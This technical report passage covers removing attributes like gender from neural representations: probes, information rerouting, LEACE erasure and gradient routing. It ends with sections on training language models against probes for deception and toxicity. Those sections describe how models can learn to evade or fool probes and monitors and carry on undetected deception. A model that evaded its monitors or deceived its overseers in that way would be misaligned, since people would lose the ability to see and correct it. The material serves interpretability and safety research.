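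1. Train fresh probes on the penalised units, including some with more capacity than the adversary. If any of them predicts gender better than chance, the adversary missed information that was in its own input.
2. Train fresh probes on the free units.
3. Train a probe on both sets of units together, to detect joint codes like the XOR example.
4. Probe every layer. If a later layer encodes gender more clearly than the penalised one, the information either came around the penalised layer or was in it in a form the probe could not read.
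5. Repeat these probes on the networks without the penalty.
6. Change the free units in both kinds of network and compare the effects on the output.

For the last test, developers can replace the free-unit values for an image of a smiling woman with those from an image of a smiling man, leaving the other values unchanged. This also replaces information about hair, pose and lighting, so they should make the same exchange between images of two smiling women as a control. If the first exchange changes 20% of the penalised network's decisions and the control changes 5%, gender accounts for roughly 15 percentage points. If the difference is only 3 points in the network without the penalty, the penalised network relies much more on gender in its free units.

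| Probes on penalised units | Probes on free units | Effect of changing gender in the free units | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Any result | Any result | The adversary missed information |
| Chance | Chance, also when probed together with the penalised units | None | Gender was removed, as far as these probes can detect |
| Chance | Chance, but above chance together with the penalised units | Larger than without the penalty | Rerouting through a joint code |
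| Chance | Better than without the penalty | Larger than without the penalty | Rerouting |
| Chance | Same as without the penalty | Larger than without the penalty | Rerouting of use; the free units already encoded gender |
| Chance | Same as without the penalty | Same as without the penalty | The free units used gender all along, and the penalty did not affect them |
| Chance | Above chance | None | Gender is encoded but unused |

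Rerouting can also occur in the case described in the first row, because an adversary can miss some information while the rest moves to free units. The comparison with the unpenalised networks is therefore still worth making. The row on rerouting of use describes the simplest two-unit network. Deleting its free unit removes half of the output's reliance on the feature when there is no penalty, and 99% of it when $\lambda = 10$.

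Gender that is encoded but unused may still affect later predictions. Many developers train a new output head on a finished encoder for another task. If gender helps to predict the new label, the new head can use gender information that the old one did not.

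## Ways to keep the information from moving, and what they cost

Rerouting requires four conditions: the attribute helps with the task, free units can carry it, the output depends on those units, and the penalty has no gradient on the weights that carry it. A remedy only has to remove one of these conditions, but in practice none blocks rerouting completely. When label and attribute are correlated, removing the attribute completely must also make the network less accurate on data with that correlation.

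### Measuring more units

Developers can extend the penalty to the units it left out, as Zhang and colleagues did when they penalised activations at several depths of an image network. In *MABR*, Yin, Wang and Ling (2025) place an adversary on every layer of a language model's encoder, without needing labels for gender or race. At each layer, a small classifier that isn't given the task label predicts whether the main model will answer an example correctly. If the classifier succeeds, they reason, the example probably contains a simple cue that the model uses as a shortcut. They flag these examples, along with those the model gets wrong. The adversaries learn to distinguish flagged examples from the rest, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to prevent this.

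They tested the method on classifying the sentiment of tweets in two dialects, African American English and mainstream US English. They measured fairness as the gap between dialects in the true positive rate, the share of tweets with a given sentiment that the model labels correctly. With the language model RoBERTa, the gap was 0.261 after ordinary training, 0.162 with the method but without its multilayer part, and 0.126 with the full method. Removing the adversaries from only the lower, middle or upper layers gave gaps between 0.148 and 0.158. With BERT, the gap was 0.145 without the multilayer part and 0.137 with it, a difference that could be due to chance because each figure averages only five runs.

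The adversaries in this method predict the flag, not the dialect. If flagged examples are equally common in both dialects, an encoder can defeat every adversary while still encoding dialect in every layer. Yin and colleagues measured the fairness of the outputs but did not probe for dialect, so their results do not show whether the network still encoded it.

A single adversary is enough in principle if it receives everything the task classifier receives. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) add a small network, the scrubber, between a language model and the task classifier. The scrubber's output is the only input to both the classifier and the adversary. They train the scrubber to maximise the entropy of the adversary's predictions rather than the adversary's loss. An adversary that confidently called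 every woman a man and every man a woman would have a high loss, but anyone could recover gender by reversing its answers. Entropy is highest when the adversary gives each gender a probability of one half.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report that newly trained probes performed close to chance on the scrubber's output. They also prove that training converges without leakage if the adversary is strong enough to predict the attribute as accurately as possible. The adversary in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments with tweets was not that strong, although its input was also a full cut.

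### Adversaries that must differ

Several adversaries on the same units may all learn to detect the same pattern and miss the same information. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, add a loss that makes them differ. Let $h_{A_i}$ be the table of hidden values that adversary $i$ computes for a batch of examples, with one row per example. The loss is

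$$L_{\text{diff}} = \lambda_{\text{diff}}\sum_{i\neq j}\big\lVert h_{A_i}^{\top}h_{A_j}\big\rVert_F^2.$$

It is zero if any two hidden units from different adversaries are orthogonal, meaning that their products add up to zero over the batch.

They used tweets in the same two dialects. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in one dialect were happy and 80% of those in the other were sad, while the test data were balanced. The table gives averages over ten runs. The linear probes predict the dialect, and guessing would be right half the time.

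| Training | Task accuracy | Gap in true positive rate | Probe on last hidden layer | Probe on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Several adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 points | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Several, with orthogonality loss | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 84.5% | 61.1% |
| Repeated projection | 68.5% | 25.1 points | 66.6% | 66.2% |

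The orthogonality loss gave the smallest gap between dialects and more consistent results from run to run, but the last hidden layer still revealed the dialect almost as clearly as with no adversary. As in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the adversaries received everything the output head did, so the dialect information cannot have been rerouted around them. Han and colleagues partly blame the pretrained encoder, which they kept fixed beneath the trainable layers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the two trainable layers between the encoder and the adversaries could have discarded the dialect. The adversaries' learning rate was also a tenth of the main network's, so they may not have kept up with its changes.

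Orthogonal features need not be independent. Suppose a unit takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often. If one adversary computes the value and another computes its square, the products of their outputs are −1, 0 and 1, which add up to zero. This satisfies the orthogonality loss, even though the value determines the square and both adversaries read the same unit. For the same reason, an orthogonality loss between the penalised and free parts of a representation does not guarantee that the free part lacks the information in the penalised part.

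The loss also weakens each adversary. If the two groups are the same size and coded as 1 and −1, orthogonal sets of features can linearly explain shares of the attribute's variance that add up to at most 1, so three equally good adversaries can explain at most a third each. Han and colleagues found that when $\lambda_{\text{diff}}$ was too large, the adversaries fitted the data poorly, and both accuracy and fairness got worse.

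### Erasing the attribute instead of penalising it

Training can satisfy a penalty by moving the information to other units. Erasure changes the values directly, so that a chosen set of units cannot carry the attribute in a given form. A cruder method is to shrink the unconstrained part of the code, as Szabó and colleagues did with pictures of cars, which leaves less room for the information there.

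*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) gives a formula for erasing everything a linear classifier could use to tell groups apart. The formula relies on a proof that a linear classifier cannot do better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average representation. Equal averages are sufficient because, for a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's average point. If all groups share that point, the classifier does no better than if it gave everyone its answer for that point.

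The formula for the edit is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x]).$$

Here $W$ rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. Of all affine edits that make the group averages equal, this one changes the representations least on average.

An invented example shows what the edit removes. It reuses the four groups from the earlier example of a misleading gender probe, but now 80% of women and 20% of men are smiling. Each pair lists the smile coordinate first and the gender coordinate second.

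| Group | Share of people | Original | After LEACE | After erasure within each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling women | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.4, −0.4) | (1, 0.2) |
| Unsmiling women | 10% | (−1, 3) | (−1.6, 1.6) | (−1, −0.2) |
| Smiling men | 10% | (1, −3) | (1.6, −1.6) | (1, 0.2) |
| Unsmiling men | 40% | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0.4) | (−1, −0.2) |

After LEACE, the average woman and the average man are both at (0, 0), so a logistic regression trained to predict gender would give everyone a probability of one half. But each group still has its own position, so a nonlinear classifier can recover gender perfectly by labelling people as women when their first coordinate is −1.6 or 0.4. Even a linear rule can do better than chance in accuracy, because labelling people as women whenever their first coordinate is positive is right for 80% of people. LEACE's guarantee applies to the classifier's loss,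 not to the accuracy of every possible cut-off.

*LEACE* reports an experiment on predicting people's professions from BERT representations of their short biographies. After gender was erased from the representations, linear classifiers predicted it no better than chance. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between women and men in true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the linear profession classifier on the erased representations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, so much of the disparity returned even though linear classifiers could no longer predict gender.

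The same work erases a property from every layer of a language model. The edits have to be fitted in order, starting with the first layer, because each one changes the input to the next layer. Erasing part-of-speech information raised the prediction loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The edits apply to the normalised values that each block reads. Skip connections carry the unedited values past the block, so the final output layer needs its own erasure.

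These edits are made after training. A network trained with the erasure in place could learn to carry the attribute in a nonlinear form. For example, a code that gives two units equal signs for men and opposite signs for women would pass through LEACE unchanged, because both units average zero in both groups. Learning such a code would be similar to rerouting, except that the attribute would move to an unmeasured pattern in the same units instead of to other units. *LEACE* leaves open whether training would find such codes.

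Erasure that also blocks nonlinear classifiers is much harder. Some researchers tried kernel methods, which compare representations through a chosen nonlinear similarity function, but an eraser fitted with one kernel worked poorly against classifiers that used another. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless developers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could hold the attribute in encrypted form.

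### What erasure leaves among people with the same label

The table also shows a problem that a stronger eraser would not solve. Among smiling people, the first coordinate after LEACE is 0.4 for women and 1.6 for men, so anyone who knows that a person is smiling can tell the person's gender from this coordinate. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some difference of this kind is unavoidable whenever the label and the attribute are associated and the representation still supports a linear task score.

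Suppose the average score is $s_1$ for smiling people and $s_0$ for unsmiling people, whatever their gender. Let $\beta$ be the share of women who smile minus the share of men who smile. The average score for women then exceeds the average for men by $\beta(s_1 - s_0)$. Linear erasure requires the averages for women and men to be equal, so either $\beta$ is zero or the average score is the same for smiling and unsmiling people. If $\beta$ is not zero, a score that still distinguishes the two groups on average must therefore differ between women and men with the same expression.

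LEACE also makes the task harder. In the example, $\beta$ is 0.6, so LEACE reduces the separation between smiling women and unsmiling men on the smile coordinate from 2 to $(1 - 0.6) \times 2 = 0.8$. It increases the separation between smiling men and unsmiling women to 3.2, but far fewer people belong to those groups. With noisy features, the network would make more errors on smiling women and unsmiling men.

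He and colleagues propose erasing the attribute separately within each label. Their method, task-conditional LEACE, removes only the directions along which women and men with the same expression differ. In the last column of the table, the smile coordinate is intact, and women and men with the same expression are in the same place. Gender can still be guessed from the representation with 80% accuracy, because smiling alone predicts it that well. The method suits a hospital that wants to share a diagnosis and nothing more, but not a developer who needs equal rates of positive answers across groups.

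They tested both methods on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which shows that the patient had already been treated. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. Ranking images by diagnosis alone therefore places an image with a tube above one without in 88.5% of pairs, counting ties as half. After LEACE, an attacker with only the erased representations scored below 88.5%, so a simple audit would have passed them. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

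Erasure within each diagnosis recovered most of the task accuracy that linear classifiers had lost, while keeping the remaining leakage within a preset margin of the leakage after LEACE. The measured benefit is mainly more accurate diagnosis, because the guarantee holds exactly only for linear classifiers and only on the data used to fit the eraser.

### Giving the information a place and cutting it off

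Developers can also let the information move, but into units that the output does not use. Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Unified Adversarial Invariance*, divide the representation into $e_1$, which predicts the label, and $e_2$, which should hold everything else. Training minimises

$$\alpha L_{pred}\big(y, \mathrm{Pred}(e_1)\big) + \beta L_{dec}\big(x, \mathrm{Dec}(\psi(e_1), e_2)\big) + \gamma L_{dis}(e_1, e_2).$$

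The decoder must rebuild the input from $e_2$ and a noisy copy of $e_1$, in which $\psi$ randomly sets some values to zero. This makes $e_2$ the more reliable place for details the decoder needs. The last term penalises overlap between the two parts. Two adversaries measure this overlap by trying to predict each part from the other. After training, only $e_1$ reaches the output.

If the unwanted information is unrelated to the task, the method needs no labels for it. The table shows how well fresh probes predicted that information from each part. Random guessing is right about 25% of the time for the chairs and 20% for the other two tasks, if all categories are equally common.

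| Images | Unwanted information | Ordinary network | $e_1$, without the overlap term | $e_1$, full method | $e_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Direction of lighting | 60% | 28% | 24% | 89% |
| Chairs | Direction the chair faces | 70% | 54% | 34% | 73% |
| Rotated digits | Angle of rotation | 59% | 41% | 34% | 77% |

For faces, the competition between prediction and reconstruction accounted for most of the effect, and accuracy in recognising the person rose from 90% to 95%. For chairs and digits, the units used for prediction still encoded some of the unwanted information. A high score for $e_2$ shows only that the assigned units hold the information, so a low score for $e_1$ is needed to show that the other units don't.

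If gender helps to predict the label, Jaiswal and colleagues need gender labels and an ordinary adversary on $e_1$, and the objectives conflict as before. In a test on credit ratings, probes predicted gender from $e_1$ with 80% accuracy, the same as always guessing the more common gender. They call this perfect invariance, but accuracy is too coarse to show that. Suppose a representation splits people into two equal groups, and the more common gender makes up 100% of one group and 60% of the other. The best guess for everyone is still the more common gender, which is right 80% of the time, yet the representation holds 0.24 bits of information about gender.

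Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and four co-authors introduced in 2024, controls where a network stores information by limiting which weights learn from each training example. A mask for each example blocks the gradient to some of the weights, so the example updates only the rest. Developers can route all examples of an unwanted kind to one region of the network and delete that region after training. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Cloud and his co-authors routed the digits 0–4 to one half of an autoencoder's encoding and 5–9 to the other half. A new decoder that received only the second half could not reconstruct 0–4 well.

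The remaining units can still learn from examples that developers fail to mark. In the two-unit network, let $v$ be the unit that developers will delete. Marked examples update only $w_v$, and the others update both weights equally. If a share $q$ of the examples is marked and both weights start at zero, $w_u$ grows $(1-q)$ times as fast as $w_v$. Without weight decay, training stops when the weights add up to 1, with

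$$w_u = \frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

If no examples are marked, deleting $v$ leaves a reliance of 0.5 on the feature. Marking half of the examples lowers this to 0.33, and marking 90% lowers it to 0.09. What $v$ has learned reduces the error left for $u$ to correct. But if developers continue training after the deletion, $u$ can take over the whole task, because it still receives the feature.

Routing works best for information found only in particular examples, such as texts on a dangerous subject. It works less well for gender in photographs, because almost every face carries some information about gender, so nobody can separate the photographs used to learn gender from those used to learn smiling.

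### Changing the data

If the attribute does not help to predict the label, training on the task does not reward the network for preserving it. Suppose 70 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men in the training data are smiling. Developers can give each smiling woman and unsmiling man a weight of 0.71, and each unsmiling woman and smiling man a weight of 1.67. All four groups then have the same total weight, so gender alone no longer predicts smiling.

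Uneven weights make the sample less informative. A standard formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, gives 168 for these 200 people. If 99 of the women and one of the men were smiling, the formula would give only 8, because two people would have half of the total weight. In the X-rays that He and colleagues used, only 170 images show a chest tube without a collapsed lung, so any reweighting would depend heavily on those images.

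Reweighting is impossible if one of the four groups is empty. Zhao and colleagues consider the extreme case in which the label and the attribute are identical. A representation without the attribute then contains nothing about the label either. Developers can collect examples for an empty group if people in that group exist. But if the attribute is part of what defines the label, no data can separate the two.

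The attribute may also remain useful when the rates are equal. Suppose the camera angle or lighting makes women's smile scores 0.5 higher than men's for the same expression. A network that detects gender can subtract this difference and make fewer mistakes, even if women and men smile equally often. A network may also encode the attribute when doing so doesn't reduce its mistakes, as happened with Elazar and Goldberg's balanced tweets.

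### The price of removing the attribute

Zhao and colleagues prove how much accuracy a representation must lose if it contains no information about the attribute. They assume that the input determines both a yes-or-no label $y$ and a yes-or-no attribute $a$, so that an unrestricted network could be perfect. With

$$\Delta = \big|P(y=1 \mid a=0) - P(y=1 \mid a=1)\big|,$$

the cross-entropy loss of any classifier on such a representation is at least $\Delta \cdot H(a)$.

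In the example with 70 smiling women and 30 smiling men, $\Delta$ is 0.4 and $H(a)$ is 1 bit, so the loss is at least 0.4 bits per face. A network that always answered "one half" would lose 1 bit. A representation with three codes achieves the lower bound exactly:

| Code | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| "Smiling" | 30, all smiling | 30, all smiling |
| "Not smiling" | 30, none smiling | 30, none smiling |
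| "Unclear" | 40, all smiling | 40, none smiling |

Each code covers as many women as men, so it gives no information about gender. A classifier can only guess for the 80 people coded "unclear", so it loses 1 bit on each of them and mislabels 40 of the 200 people.

The encoder's earlier layers must carry gender to assign these codes, because only smiling women and unsmiling men can be "unclear". The code also reveals gender to anyone who knows the label, since every smiling person with the code "unclear" is a woman. He and colleagues prove that this kind of leak occurs whenever the label and attribute are associated. Even if perfect nonlinear erasure makes a representation independent of the attribute, the representation must reveal something about the attribute among people with the same label if it is still informative about the label.

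At the other extreme, a representation can keep everything about the label. Zhao and colleagues show that it must then contain at least $I(a;y)$ bits about the attribute, which is 0.12 bits in this example. Developers can also compromise by using each of the two representations for a random half of the people, which gives a loss of 0.2 bits and reveals 0.06 bits about gender.

The bound is lower when the groups are unequal in size. If women make up 90% of the population, $H(a)$ is 0.47 bits and the loss is at least 0.19 bits. Zhao and colleagues explain that a classifier can then achieve invariance by making more errors on the smaller group. The loss may therefore be low on average but high for that group.

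The theorem describes a population in which label and attribute are correlated. On other data, removing the attribute can improve accuracy. Han and colleagues trained adversaries on tweets in which dialect and sentiment were linked, and accuracy on balanced tweets rose from 71.6% to about 74%. It rose because the link in the training data was misleading in the test data. The effect of removing an attribute on accuracy therefore depends on where developers will use the model.

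Yuzhe Yang and four co-authors studied the fairness of medical imaging models in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), using images from radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, including six collections of chest X-rays. Correcting for demographic shortcuts produced models that were fair on data like their training data, but often not on data from elsewhere. The models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest in new settings. Developers could therefore use a probe to measure this information and choose among models before they have data from a new hospital. But the study compared finished models, so something other than weaker encoding may have helped these models stay fair.

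## Penalties on the internal states of language models

A probe can help developers choose among finished models, as in the study of medical images by Yuzhe Yang and his co-authors. Some researchers also want to use probes during training to change how language models behave. They want to remove traits such as toxicity or deception from the model's own behaviour, rather than remove information about the person in a photograph.

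Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). To build a toxicity probe, researchers label texts that the model has written as toxic or harmless, then train a classifier to predict the label from one layer's activations. Probes are most attractive for properties that the text does not show. When a model gives a false answer, a reader cannot tell whether it made a mistake or represented the truth internally and wrote something else, but a probe for deception might be able to.

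*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Neel Nanda, 2026) describes several ways to train on such a probe. Developers can add the probe's score to the loss, so that the gradient passes through the probe and training changes the weights to lower the score. They can also use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely, without passing a gradient through the probe. In other designs, the probe receives activations from a frozen copy of the model, or from the model before training began.

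| Use of the score | Activations that the probe receives | Gradient through the probe? | Does the score change if the activations change but the text does not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term in the loss | The model in training | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | The model in training | No | Yes |
| Reward | A frozen copy given the same text | No | No |
| Choice of training examples | The model before training | No | No |

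If the score depends only on the text, a model gains nothing by moving the property to other units.

With the score in the loss, all four premises for rerouting can hold. Deception may help the model with its task. In an ordinary transformer, the architecture of most language models, one layer's activations for all tokens together form a full cut, but a linear probe measures only a single weighted sum of them. For activations $h$, probe weights $w$ and a constant $b$, the probe's probability and its gradient are

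$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial h} = p(1-p)\,w.$$

The penalty pushes the activations only along $w$, so later layers can use every direction at right angles to $w$. As with the two units that share a weight, the penalty may still weaken the property in those directions if the same earlier weights also produce it along $w$.

### The rule against training on probes

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, and never on the method that produced the output or on the technique used to analyse that method. Otherwise, he argues, the model learns to defeat the technique, and developers can no longer see its misbehaviour where they most need to. Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours aligned thoughts and partly favours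 unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Experiments have since confirmed that language models can learn to evade a fixed monitor used in their training.

When a penalty is based on a probe's readings, the property may persist where the probe does not measure it, as in the rerouting argument, and the probe may also stop working. The second problem is small for the smile classifier, because people can label the photographs by gender. Developers can then train a new probe to find out whether the penalty worked. A new probe for deception needs correctly labelled examples of the penalised model deceiving someone, which are hard to obtain if the text looks honest.

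### Byrnes's separation of beliefs and desires

Steven Byrnes accepts this objection for language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he calls the straightforward version of such training "almost definitely a very bad idea". He makes an exception for cases where researchers understand a model so well that no problematic thoughts could go undetected, but he considers this unlikely. In this report's terms, the penalty would then cover a full cut and detect every form in which the cut could hold the property.

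Byrnes defends a different design, based on the human brain. People feel distress when they believe that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Byrnes infers that the brain's innate reward system responds to particular activations in a learned model of the world, which makes it a kind of probe with its output connected to the reward. The brain nevertheless keeps an accurate picture of the friend's situation. Byrnes attributes this to the brain storing beliefs and desires in different places, and updating beliefs when predictions fail but desires through reward. He suggests thinking of desires as a linear function that takes a thought or plan from the beliefs and scores how good it is.

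The probe in this design reads the beliefs, and its score affects only the desires. No gradient from the reward reaches the weights that encode the property, so training cannot directly move the property to where the probe would miss it. Dreyer and colleagues protected their penalty similarly by freezing all the layers up to the one where they measured the unwanted feature. A language model lacks this separation because the same weights encode both what it predicts and what it tends to do.

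Byrnes added a correction to his essay after publication. Suppose an honest plan earns a reward of 0.6, and a deceptive plan earns 1 but loses 2 if the probe detects it. Training favours the honest plan over a deceptive plan that the probe detects. But if the system's beliefs already contain a deceptive plan that the probe misses, that plan earns the full 1, and training will reinforce it once the system happens to try it. Training could also reach such a plan gradually, through intermediate plans that the probe detects less often. This matches rerouted use, in which free units encoded the attribute from the start and the output came to rely on them more. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than a probe in a language model's loss, because the reward cannot directly create the undetected plan.

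He does not think the protection is complete in people either. Someone who finds eye contact overwhelming may learn to relate to others without triggering the innate reaction, while still understanding perfectly well that another person is angry.

Nobody has shown how to build the separation into a competitive language model. One commenter on the essay proposed using gradient routing, which restricts which weights each example can update, so that rewards from a probe would change only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter noted that such weights may not exist, and that training might still undermine the probe indirectly.

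### How costly it is to avoid the probe

Nanda treats the danger as an empirical question. Gradient descent usually finds the solution that is easiest to learn, so if a model can do its task only by defeating the probe, the probe has to be very robust. If the model can also do the task in the way that developers want, defeating the probe only has to be harder than learning the wanted behaviour. Similarly, the penalty on the two-unit network worked much better when the free unit was hard to use.

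By this argument, the risk that a model will keep a penalised property in another form depends on how easily it can re-encode the property and how much it gains by keeping it. Training can easily rotate one direction in a layer, but it can't easily reorganise a computation that serves many purposes. There is also more pressure to preserve deception that earns a large reward than to preserve a stylistic habit. Nanda would worry little about penalising a model's internal states to make it write tidier computer code.

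If the probe's score is used as a loss, training can calculate the small change in activations that lowers it, whereas a reward only lets training select among answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, half of them lies, and the probe flags 95% of the lies and no honest answers. The unflagged answers are 500 honest ones and 25 lies, so training mostly reinforces honesty. If 980 of the answers were lies, the same probe would pass 20 honest answers and 49 lies. An accurate probe can therefore give a misleading reward when the wanted behaviour is rare, and the problem gets worse if the undetected lies also do better on the task.

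Nanda finds reinforcement learning less concerning because it passes no gradient through the probe. A commenter on his essay expects the reverse, because training with a gradient through one probe will probably teach the model to evade only that probe, while a strategy found by reinforcement learning may work against others too.

Some people expect training on internal states to become necessary. They argue that training on outputs cannot distinguish a model that behaves well for the intended reasons from one that behaves well to pass the test, because both produce the same text. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) argues more tentatively for training on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and acknowledges that this also partly optimises for hidden misbehaviour. Nanda adds that all training optimises some imperfect measure, so he sees no reason in principle to allow training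 on such measures for behaviour but forbid it for internal states.

### A toxicity probe in the loss and in the choice of examples

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two of these designs. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a small language model that had not been trained to be harmless, to reply to toxic comments from an online discussion archive. A separate classifier judged whether each reply was toxic. They trained each probe on 500 examples, using layer 20 activations averaged over the tokens of the reply.

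In one experiment, they trained the model on 10,000 toxic comments and added the probe's probability to the loss:

$$L_{total} = L_{LM} + \lambda\, p_{probe}(h),$$

where $L_{LM}$ is the usual loss for predicting the text. The probe stayed fixed, and its gradient reached the model's weights.

In the other experiment, the original model wrote five replies $y$ to each comment $x$. The probe selected the least toxic reply, $y^+$, and the most toxic, $y^-$, and training then used direct preference optimisation:

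$$L_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, $\pi_{ref}$ is the original model's probability, and $\beta$ limits how far the two drift apart. The loss does not include the probe, and it falls as the model favours $y^+$ more strongly over $y^-$.

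The table shows how many of 100 replies were toxic after training and how well three kinds of probe then detected toxicity. Before training, 22 or 23 replies were toxic. Wehner and Fritz used the original probes to train the model. They trained the held-out probes at the start but did not use them to train the model, and they trained the new probes on the finished model. Probe scores are areas under the curve.

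| Training | Toxic replies | Original probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one probe in the loss | 35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, ten probes in the loss | 35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Preferences from a text classifier | 11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
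| Preferences from ten probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Adding the probe to the loss had little effect. Three fewer toxic replies in 100 is well within sampling error, and each result comes from a single training run. A stronger penalty did not clearly help. In a preliminary comparison that used ten probes in turn, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 1,000 changed the count of toxic replies from 37 to 34.

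Rerouting was plausible in this experiment, since representing toxicity should help a model to predict toxic text and the penalty left most directions in the layer free. But the original probe still detected toxicity with a score of 0.942, so toxicity was still represented along the penalised direction. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training lowered the probe's scores for all replies but kept their order. For example, if a toxic reply has $w\cdot h + b = 2$ and a harmless one has −2, the probe's probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Shifting both replies by −4 along the probe's direction gives 0.12 and 0.002. This reduces the average penalty from 0.50 to 0.06 without removing or rerouting any information. The probe still ranks the toxic reply higher, and a lower threshold restores its accuracy.

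When one probe was in the loss, new probes recovered the lost accuracy, scoring 0.973. Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining makes a varied set of probes largely unnecessary. The support for this is thin, because in the preference experiments the new probes scored slightly lower than the held-out ones. Using ten probes made no difference to toxicity in either experiment, although their weights pointed in quite different directions (average cosine similarity 0.25). However, detection after preference training was better with ten probes, with a held-out score of 0.994 instead of 0.938.

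Preference training worked much better against toxicity, and the probes remained accurate. The argument for rerouting does not apply here, because the probe scored the replies before training began, so later changes in activations could not affect the scores. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model also had a reason to preserve the features that distinguished the preferred replies. That might explain why probes did worse after training with the text classifier, even though the model had no probe to evade in that case either. The results do not show whether the model stopped computing toxic content or still represented it while writing harmless replies. Toxicity is easy to label from text, which made the new probes possible.

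### Rewards from a frozen copy

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes using probes as rewards to train the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long answers about subjects such as law and biology. The probes were trained on labels from a larger model, which used web search to check whether claims were supported. One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim as likely false, the model must keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes grade the retractions and corrections, and their scores form part of the reward.

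The grading probes received the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. According to Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, this lets training continue without the new model learning to evade the probes.

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 of those percentage points come from the trained model making fewer on its own. Another 13 come from retracting and correcting individual claims, and 35 from inserting these retractions and corrections into the answer as the model writes, which makes later errors less likely. The total also depends on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Inserting corrections helped even without the new training. The trained model still made about 63 claims per answer when it wrote without inserted corrections, so it had not simply become less informative.

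In a comparison from one training run, the grading probes worked about as well on the trained model's own activations as on the frozen copy's. This supports a narrower claim than Goodfire's conclusion that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations", because the reward depended only on the text. The model could not raise the reward by changing its representations while writing the same words. None of its own units were penalised, so moving information to other units would not have avoided a penalty. The model could still have learned to write text that the probes on the frozen copy misclassified, and checking for that requires grading the claims independently. Prasad and colleagues graded the claims for the evaluation with much the same process they used for the probes' training labels, and added manual checks.

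False claims are also a relatively favourable case, because a model that does not know a fact can earn reward by retracting the claim. The wanted behaviour was therefore easy to learn, as Nanda's argument requires. Prasad and colleagues accept that further training could make evasion easier than honesty.

The transfer of the probes is stronger evidence the further the model's activations moved. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports results for four other models after reinforcement learning. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the original models, and the probe's score changed by at most 0.002. These models changed too little to test whether a probe survives change. Goodfire's model did change its behaviour, but its scores on standard benchmarks were nearly the same as before.

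Probes can also be used to judge ordinary quality. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a linear probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter judge reached an F-score of 0.805 with 100 training questions and 0.834 with 1,000. Probes take little compute, so developers have a reason to train on them even when safety is not their aim.

### Keeping one detector out of training

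Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) shares some of the critics' premises, including that a model will learn to fool a probe if developers simply train through it. In another of the essay's examples, a model learns mathematics from texts written in pirate speech. If developers delete the pirate direction from each gradient, the model learns another way to represent the style, because the style still helps it predict the texts. This example applies the rerouting argument to a blocked update instead of a penalty, but the essay gives no measurements. Goodfire's solution is to avoid working against what a model learns from the data, and it reports unpublished methods that training has not yet circumvented.

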